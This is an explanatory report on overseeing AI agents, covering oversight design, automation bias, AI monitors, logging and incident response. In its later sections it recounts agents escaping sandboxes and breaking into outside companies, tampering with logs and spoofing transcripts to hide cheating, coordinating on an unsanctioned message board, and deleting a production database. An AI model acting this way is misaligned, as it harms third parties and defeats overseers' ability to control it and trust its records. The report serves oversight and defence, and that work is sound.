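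Agents can also cause harm through their interactions, even without an attacker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and IMDA uses the same three headings. Agents miscoordinate when they interpret a user's intent differently and work towards different goals. In IMDA's example of conflict, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. One agent could promise a customer a refund that the other then refuses, even though both are following their instructions.

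Collusion is the hardest problem for a deployer to prevent. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if nobody instructed them to. Researchers have studied this in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. Agents are ordinarily allowed to watch competitors' prices, and each company sees only its own agent, so a competition authority would have a better chance of noticing the pattern.

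Ordinary mistakes accumulate too. IMDA describes a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and later agents order too much or too little as a result. If each agent in a chain of five is right 98% of the time and none catches another's errors, the chain is right about 90% of the time (0.98^5). With ten agents, the figure is about 82%. Real errors won't be fully independent, and a good chain will include checks, but a system can still fail much more often than any of its agents does when tested alone.

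IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. Meanwhile, it advises deployers to test agents together as well as separately, limit the memory they share, and have them communicate in structured formats, which leave less room for unintended instructions than free text. The six agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes an action with moderate stakes. This protects against one faulty agent, but much less against a false figure that all of them have accepted.

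### What tight limits cost

The main objection to these limits is that an agent is useful because it can find its own way through a task. If the retailer fixes the procedure, caps the payments and withholds most of the tools, it may end up paying more for something that works like a script. IMDA partly agrees, saying that some tasks suit a deterministic workflow better. But however rigid the later steps are, the refund agent can still read an angry, rambling message and work out which parcel the customer means, which a script can't do.

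The case studies in IMDA's framework give some idea of how companies make the trade. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
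| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos completed the switch in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, even though the agent can't act alone on four tickets in ten. But Dayos also sells the underlying product, and IMDA's account doesn't include an error rate. The first row looks optimistic. Staff can reverse a password reset, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, that won't undo what the impostor has already done.

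Agents that mostly read and draft can save a lot of time even with hardly any power to act. Cyber Sierra, another Singapore company, built a system that answers security questionnaires from a client's policies and past responses. The company says the system cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution in Hong Kong. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth, and leaves every decision to its staff.

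Limiting an agent's access to information is a greater drawback when the agent is useful because it connects information from different sources. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, runs 26 agents across the company and gives them as much information as possible so they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing event. But its first agent that talks to outsiders sees only a selected set of data, and employees vet each incoming message before it reaches the agent. Vetting every message must use up much of the time the agent saves, and the company expects to stop doing it as the agent improves.

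Limits can also speed up adoption. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, while those at the highest must wait until the company has software that enforces its policies as they run. Agents built into suppliers' products stay inside those products by default. A team that accepts a narrow scope therefore gets its agent approved sooner.

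Official guidance differs on how much benefit to give up to reduce risk. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Taken literally, that rules out Terminal 3's payroll agent, which IMDA presents as an example to learn from. The agencies' position is a reasonable default for a power company or a defence ministry, which are among their intended readers. It seems too strict for a retailer, because a $50 refund is a small and measurable risk even though the customer's account contains personal data.

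The Government of Canada takes a middle course in which permissions grow with experience. The danger is that confirmation steps are gradually relaxed, as Joshi and colleagues describe. The refund formula provides a simple check against this. To raise the refund cap from $50 to $100 and keep its largest loss at $833, the retailer must be able to stop the agent in five minutes instead of ten.

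## Human oversight and where it fails

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people approve, watch, correct or stop an AI system. Permission limits cap the damage an agent can do, but people still have to find the errors it makes inside those limits. For example, a retailer that counts on stopping its refund agent within five minutes needs someone to notice a problem in that time.

### Forms of oversight

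Organisations supervise agents in four main ways, and often combine them. Take an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for a large company:

- Approving each action: the agent prepares every payment, and a clerk confirms it before any money moves.
- Approving only consequential actions: the agent pays small, routine invoices alone and asks a clerk about large sums or new suppliers.
- Watching and stepping in: the agent pays everything while a clerk follows a live display and can halt it.
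- Reviewing afterwards: an accountant checks some or all of the payments the next day.

Requiring human approval before an AI agent acts can prevent an error. Monitoring the agent as it acts helps only when an error unfolds slowly enough for someone to interrupt, so it can't stop a bank transfer that takes a second. Reviewing its actions afterwards can correct a reversible error and stop it from happening again. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision no longer manages risk effectively once AI acts autonomously. Their claim seems right for a leaked customer file but too strong for an overpayment that a regular supplier will return.

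The Government of Canada tells departments to include a confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, for example by sending, publishing, spending or updating a record. The only exception is for actions that have a demonstrably low expected impact and are also trivially reversible, such as moving a draft between folders. A routine email to one client needs confirmation because it cannot be unsent, even though its impact is low. So does a change to a table of benefit rates, because a wrong figure, though easy to change back, could affect thousands of people first. One example in the government's guide, a high-autonomy scheduler that books a meeting and then tells the user, qualifies for the exception only if cancelling an invitation counts as trivial.

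IMDA would also require approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, even when the type of action is routine. In one of its case studies, the Chinese technology company Tencent lets its coding agent read files freely but requires approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval to run a command can be permanent, though the system can require approval again if a later command resembles the approved one but looks suspicious.

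### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to be able to see and understand what the agent is doing, and needs the time to consider it and the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), add self-control and suitable intentions to these requirements. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared, for example, has a reason not to check them closely.

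Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes several of these conditions a design requirement for high-risk systems. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

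Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

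Neither article sets a maximum caseload, so a company could give a well-trained clerk an excellent display and full authority but still send her far more payments than she can read. Canada's guide comes closer to addressing this, because it tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with fatigue.

Users of popular products may not even be able to see and refuse what an agent does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set any permissions for the remote browser, so users could not approve or deny what the agent did there. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without earlier permissions, but reopening an old one restored whatever permissions the user had granted in it, perhaps weeks before.

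Ensuring that reviewers understand what they are approving is harder. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. Tencent's agent translates a cryptic database command into a plain statement that it will make a backup and leave the original unchanged. But IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so a fluent explanation can reassure a reviewer even when it is inaccurate. Reviewers may also lack information that developers have. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know about failure modes that the organisation using the product may never learn about, often because of commercial confidentiality.

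### How many errors get through

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,200 payments a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 12 errors. At 45 seconds each, checking every payment takes 15 hours, or about two full-time clerks. The number of errors left is

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − share of errors reviewed × share of those caught)

If the clerks catch 80% of the errors they see, checking everything lets through 12 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 2.4 errors a day. Checking a random tenth takes only 1.5 hours, but lets through 12 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), or about 11.

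The company can get more from those 1.5 hours by choosing which 120 payments to check. If it picks invoices with new bank details or odd amounts, and these contain 60% of the errors, about 6.2 errors get through instead of 11. It could also simply check the largest payments, which doesn't require any ability to predict errors. Say the largest 120 average $5,000 and the other 1,080 average $200, errors are equally likely in both groups, and each error loses the whole payment:

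| Review | Hours a day | Errors that get through | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | $8,160 |
| Every payment | 15 | 2.4 | $1,632 |
| A random tenth | 1.5 | 11.0 | $7,507 |
| The largest tenth | 1.5 | 11.0 | $3,360 |

Checking the largest tenth catches no more errors than random checking, but it cuts the expected loss by more than half. The numbers would differ for an agent that decides benefit claims, where a small sum can matter greatly to the person who doesn't receive it.

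Random checks are still worth some of the clerk's time because they can reveal errors where nobody expected any. But if 1% of payments contain errors, a clerk who checks 120 random payments a day and catches 80% of the errors in them will find none on about 38% of days, so one clean day doesn't prove that the agent is reliable.

All these results depend on the assumption that clerks catch 80% of the errors in front of them.

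### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information links automation bias to a system's past reliability, which implies that improving an agent can make its reviewers worse at catching its errors. A clerk who has approved 99 correct payments in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Experts are susceptible too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

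The largest recent experiment on agents comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results. In August 2026 the company replaced approval prompts with an automated check as the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

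The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch far fewer than 80% of them. At the testers' rate, two clerks who spent 15 hours checking every invoice would let 10.4 errors through. One alert clerk who checked a random tenth of the invoices would let 11.0 through and take a tenth of the time.

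The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The same users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents is more informative. A plan gives them something to disagree with, and they see it before the work begins, when corrections take less effort.

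Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents relied heavily on frequent prompts, which took up a lot of users' time, so it is not surprising that people try to avoid them.

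### Watching instead of approving

Users who stop approving each action may still be overseeing the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

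That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and the study can't measure what users missed. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws.

*SWE-chat* (2026) offers an academic comparison, using sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then told it to correct something. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that the agent did this much more often, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The two samples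 differ, and developers who publish their logs may not resemble Anthropic's other customers. Still, a company that expects its agent to ask when in doubt should check how often it does.

*SWE-chat* also suggests that thin review can miss security weaknesses. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Less scrutiny is one possible reason, but the projects and developers probably differed too.

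Nearly all these figures come from programmers, who can test whether the agent's work is correct, whereas an official reviewing a benefits decision has no such test. Studies of government only partly fill this gap. Rystrøm and colleagues examined recent, highly cited research on AI in public administration and found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. In 31%, the researchers studied a different system from the one that motivated the work. How officials treat a risk score may therefore be a poor guide to how they would supervise an agent that acts between their checks.

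### Ben Green's objection

Requiring human review may make matters worse if people are poor reviewers. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency can adopt an unreliable fraud detector that it would otherwise struggle to defend by promising that an official will make the final decision. When the detector wrongly accuses someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had neither the time nor the information to disagree.

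Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

One reply is that these failures are specific to bad arrangements. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as achievable if an organisation meets their conditions, and people rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do engage when the question is worth asking. Another reply is that institutional review happens before a system goes into use and can't correct an individual case. A claimant whose file contains an unusual fact needs someone with the power to override the output. Green's procedure would also be slow for an office assistant whose tools change every month, though this objection is weaker when a system decides who receives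 a benefit.

These replies limit Green's conclusion more than they refute it. A reviewer can help a claimant who appeals and still be useless for screening thousands of routine decisions. Green's demand for evidence also exposes a weakness in Article 14. It requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but a deployer can have a capable reviewer without knowing how many errors she catches.

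IMDA's framework would help supply that evidence. It advises organisations to audit approvals by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A very low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent's actions rarely need correcting. A fast response is ambiguous too, since an experienced clerk may need only three seconds to recognise a familiar invoice.

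It would be better to test reviewers directly. Anthropic's experiment could serve as a model, because the dangerous text appeared only in the prompt and nothing harmful could run. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. An employer could add a few known errors to the invoice queue each week and measure how many the reviewer catches instead of assuming 80%. Managers would also see when they had given a reviewer too much to do, before an error reached a supplier and they blamed her for it.

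### Loss of skill

Reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes. Feng and colleagues list deskilling among the harms that agents may cause gradually. The Government of Canada considers maintaining skills a prerequisite for meaningful oversight, and warns that employees who hand over decisions may become slower to notice problems. IMDA is also concerned about new staff, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks through which people have usually learned a job. For example, a senior accountant can spot a suspicious invoice because she once processed thousands of them, but her successor may lack that experience.

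Both governments present this as a risk but don't measure it. Some evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors also still did the procedure themselves, whereas people who only approve an agent's work get less practice.

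Canada's guide suggests that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare results. This can reveal a decline in the agent's performance or in the experts' own skills. If clerks processed 12 of the 1,200 invoices themselves each day, they would keep in practice with little extra work, though they should not see the agent's answer first. IMDA adds that such exercises help staff keep paying suppliers if the agent breaks down.

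### AI systems as monitors

IMDA suggests supplementing human oversight with agents that monitor other agents. Claude Code's auto mode instead replaces most human approvals with a monitor. The monitor is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Anthropic reports one case at the company in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

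The main attraction of a monitor is that it doesn't get tired. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

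Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the monitor helps, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test provides better evidence for OpenAI's automated review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% with full access to 5.8%.

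There are also reasons to distrust monitors. The classifier still allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate for ordinary use. A monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if the same developer trained both on similar data. An agent may also act in ways that escape monitoring. *SWE-chat* cites an analysis by the Transluce Docent Team that found severe cases in 1.9% of its sessions. People may also come to over-trust a monitor that usually performs well, as they did the agent.

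When an automated monitor adds to human approval, the user can still catch a problem it misses, but when it replaces that approval, the action goes ahead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that ChatGPT appeared to use automated checks to tighten permissions, while Claude and Codex used them to review actions that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

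A monitor can also select what people review. If it could reliably pick out the 120 invoices that contained most of the errors, the clerk's 1.5 hours would be much better used. Someone would still have to be available to respond. When a supervisor is unreachable, or an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default. The invoice agent might then leave a supplier unpaid until Monday, but that is usually less harmful than paying a stranger.

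## Records, shutdown and incident response

If the invoice agent does pay a stranger, someone has to stop it, work out which other payments went wrong and try to get the money back. Recoverability, the second principle that Canada added for agents, means preparing for this. It requires logs that the agent can't alter, a stop mechanism outside the agent, actions that people can reverse, and a tested way to return to a safe state. A weakness in one undermines the others. For example, a company that can stop its agent at once but has no reliable log won't know which payments to recall or when it is safe to restart.

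### What a useful log records

Engineers can often investigate a fault in conventional software by running the program again with the same input. This works less well for an agent, because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 named this as an obstacle to investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The log therefore has to preserve what the agent received and did the first time. For a bad payment, that would include:

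- the time, the agent's identity, and the person or agent it was working for;
- the versions of the model and harness, the standing instructions and the permissions in force;
- everything the agent read, such as the invoice and any emails about it;
- each tool call, with the details the agent filled in and the result;
- calls that the harness refused;
- any approval, with the approver's name and the text she saw;
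- the model's written reasoning, if it produces any.

Logs should include refused calls, which are easy to leave out because they had no effect. If an agent has tried 40 times to pay an account that isn't on the approved list, its owner should know before it tries again.

Which software writes the log also matters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make a scoring program accept their cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts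 the investigators examined were spoofed.

An agent's own account of its work is therefore weak evidence. The harness, the network gateway and the payment system can each keep a separate record, in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the agent's transcript shows one payment and the bank's record shows two, the investigator can start with the payment missing from the transcript.

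### Logging and privacy

A complete log of an agent that handles benefit claims would contain a second copy of everything claimants told the agency about their health, income and families. That conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised the tension. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new demands for evidence with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident occurs.

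Keeping too few records can also hurt users. According to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites, and the company can't warn the affected users because it can't match the images to accounts. Separating images from accounts may well have protected users' privacy until the leak.

Deciding how long to keep logs is also difficult. Manifold Security, an AI security company, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. In a typical case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the first action weeks before the public heard about it, and perhaps before its own staff began to investigate.

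A workable compromise is to keep a thin record for a year and the full text for perhaps 90 days. The thin record would hold times, identities, tools and permissions, plus a fingerprint of each document (a short code that changes if the document does). Investigators could then confirm which version of an invoice the agent had read without the log storing the invoice. Only investigators would have access to the full text, and any suspected incident would suspend deletion. If an incident stayed hidden for six months, the full text would already be gone, but keeping every claimant's medical history indefinitely in case this happens seems disproportionate.

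### Stopping, undoing and restarting

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to a paid service in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. At roughly $3.33 a call and more than 250 calls a minute, a $500 budget enforced by separate software would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in under a minute. A stop instruction in the agent's prompt would have relied on the agent to notice the loop.

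Participants in NIST's workshop noted that isolating one machine may not prevent further unauthorised activity, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. As well as switching off the computer that runs the agent, a proper shutdown withdraws the agent's keys, halts any sub-agents and cancels queued actions. It should also leave a clear record of unfinished work. If the invoice agent has paid a supplier but not yet marked the invoice as paid, a careless restart could pay the supplier twice.

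Some actions can be undone only if someone has prepared for it. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a software supplier to automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The chief executive attributed this to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation (IT Brew, *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems*). A confirmation step might have helped, though reviewers approve dangerous commands surprisingly often. It would be safer to let the agent only mark records for deletion, have other software remove them a week later, and keep the backups under an account that the agent can't use.

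Lastly, the organisation needs a tested way to return to a safe state, meaning a configuration it knows to be sound and can keep working from. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to rehearse shutdowns and restarts and practise rebuilding systems from backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. That advice concerns cyber-attacks in general, but a retailer could use the same exercise to check whether its staff can still handle refunds by hand when the agent is off.

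### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which groups ten practices for managing incidents with highly capable agents into five stages. In line with federal terminology, the agencies call these "super intelligence" (SI) agents.

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
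| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimum access, single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network destinations, clear instructions on scope |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, a channel for reports from affected outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, harness, host machine and network; planting decoys that reveal an agent out of bounds |
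| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Staging attacks on monitors; keeping agents away from monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving the model, its environment, its tool calls and refused actions; having people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilding from verified copies; testing the shutdown mechanism and other controls |
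| Report | 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't the final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Making the reports the law requires, then sharing details of incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Sharing details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Much of this is ordinary computer security, but the agencies' strong distrust of the agent is newer. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If investigators use AI to analyse an incident, they should cross-check the results with models from outside the original model's family to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

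According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a system should be shut down when its monitors stop working as well as when it behaves badly. Before restarting it, developers can replay the incident to confirm that the stronger controls would have caught it.

The advice on recovery during training has no close equivalent in conventional software. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If an agent cheats on a test and developers penalise only the cheating they detect, the agent may learn to cheat less visibly. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misconduct harder to detect.

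### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator has set "to define the intended task scope" or "to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, whether or not it harms an outsider.

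A near-miss is an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The 40 refused payments would probably qualify.

A cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or its information is the target, while a control incident is one in which an AI system is the source. One event can be both, but an agent may cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment with its own valid credentials or moving a robot arm when it shouldn't.

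Only the operator's limits count in deciding whether an event is a control incident. The Australian gym case, for example, was a control incident only if the assistant's operator had at least implicitly ruled out breaking a gym's booking rules, and if one lost place on a waiting list is "significant". The other customer's loss doesn't establish either condition.

### The definition applied to cases from 2026

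The Hugging Face break-in easily meets the definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The main model responsible was an unreleased research model, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to noze, about 700 took part in the attack.

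Accounts of the agents' aim differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to noze's summary, METR's later investigation found that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Either way, nobody had told them to leave the test environment. This was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

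Hugging Face had begun to respond before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. CyberScoop reports that the underlying behaviour had emerged in May, more than two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company apparently had suitable monitors but did not rely on them in its research environment.

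Anthropic's cases are less clear-cut. Three Claude models compromised the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, by an executive of the security firm Optiv. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure (The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026)).

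The operator had told these models to break into something, but not into real companies. They may still meet the definition, because the exercise had an intended scope and the agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. But it seems odd to describe this mainly as a failure of the agents. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. Its case and Anthropic's were both traced to the same outside evaluation partner, so fixing that partner's network settings might have prevented both.

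A Google evaluation in May 2026 is an even harder case for the word "uninstructed". AI Central reports that the evaluators invented a domain name for a fictional target that turned out to belong to a real company. Gemini then got into that company's systems and those of two others. The operator had arguably directed the agent to attack the first company, though by mistake, so on a strict reading the worst error in the evaluation would fall outside the definition.

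Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, documented attempts by OpenAI agents to extract data from a university library in New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that one agent had accessed public and non-public files in the country's Medicare statistics database and written files to an internal server, according to AI Central. This looks like a control incident even if OpenAI never wrote a rule against entering that database, because the definition includes implicit limits.

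The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. Help Net Security describes how Mandiant's testers misled a company's internal assistant into copying confidential code to an account the testers controlled. If the testers had been criminals, the company would have suffered a serious cybersecurity incident but not a control incident.

### How long notification took

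Comparisons of delay depend on the date from which each delay is measured. Some of the dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which traces the evaluations back to April.

| Case | First known activity | Disclosure or notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July (warning signs earlier) | 21 July, publicly | Under two weeks from the break-in |
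| Anthropic, three organisations | April | 30 July, publicly | Three months or more; days after the review |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September, publicly | About four months |
| OpenAI and Australia | March or earlier | 10 September, to the authorities | About six months; 84 days from detection |

Anthropic was quick once it started looking, but it didn't start for months. In the Australian case, OpenAI seems to have known for much of the time. TechRadar's contributor, the Mitiga executive, counted the 84 days. Counting back from 10 September gives 18 June, which fits AI Central's report that OpenAI waited three months after detecting the activity. If OpenAI understood what it had detected only later, the delay was shorter, but Australia still went nearly three months without knowing about the intrusion, so it couldn't check its own systems for it.

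Companies have good reason to investigate before they speak, because early accounts are often wrong, but OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face suggests that they can correct themselves later. OpenAI (2026) followed its first statement with dated updates as its investigation continued. As Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. An affected organisation can do a lot with a warning and a list of compromised accounts, even without knowing why the agents acted as they did.

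METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations first, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour emerged.

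### Criticisms of the American practices

A TechRadar contributor objects that the practices neglect the organisations reached by escaped agents. He counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers, and more than 80 in a wider tally. He works for a security vendor, so his figures are worth checking.

The cases described above involve 11 outside organisations: Hugging Face, three in Anthropic's disclosure, three in Google's, one in Meta's and the three that Transluce named. OpenAI's technical report mentions other third parties, according to Axios. His estimate that about half of the 30 cases reached an outsider is therefore plausible, though the total depends on whether an evaluation that compromised three companies counts as one case or three. Manifold's 59 incidents fall between his two figures, but Manifold also sells security, and its ledger starts in July 2025.

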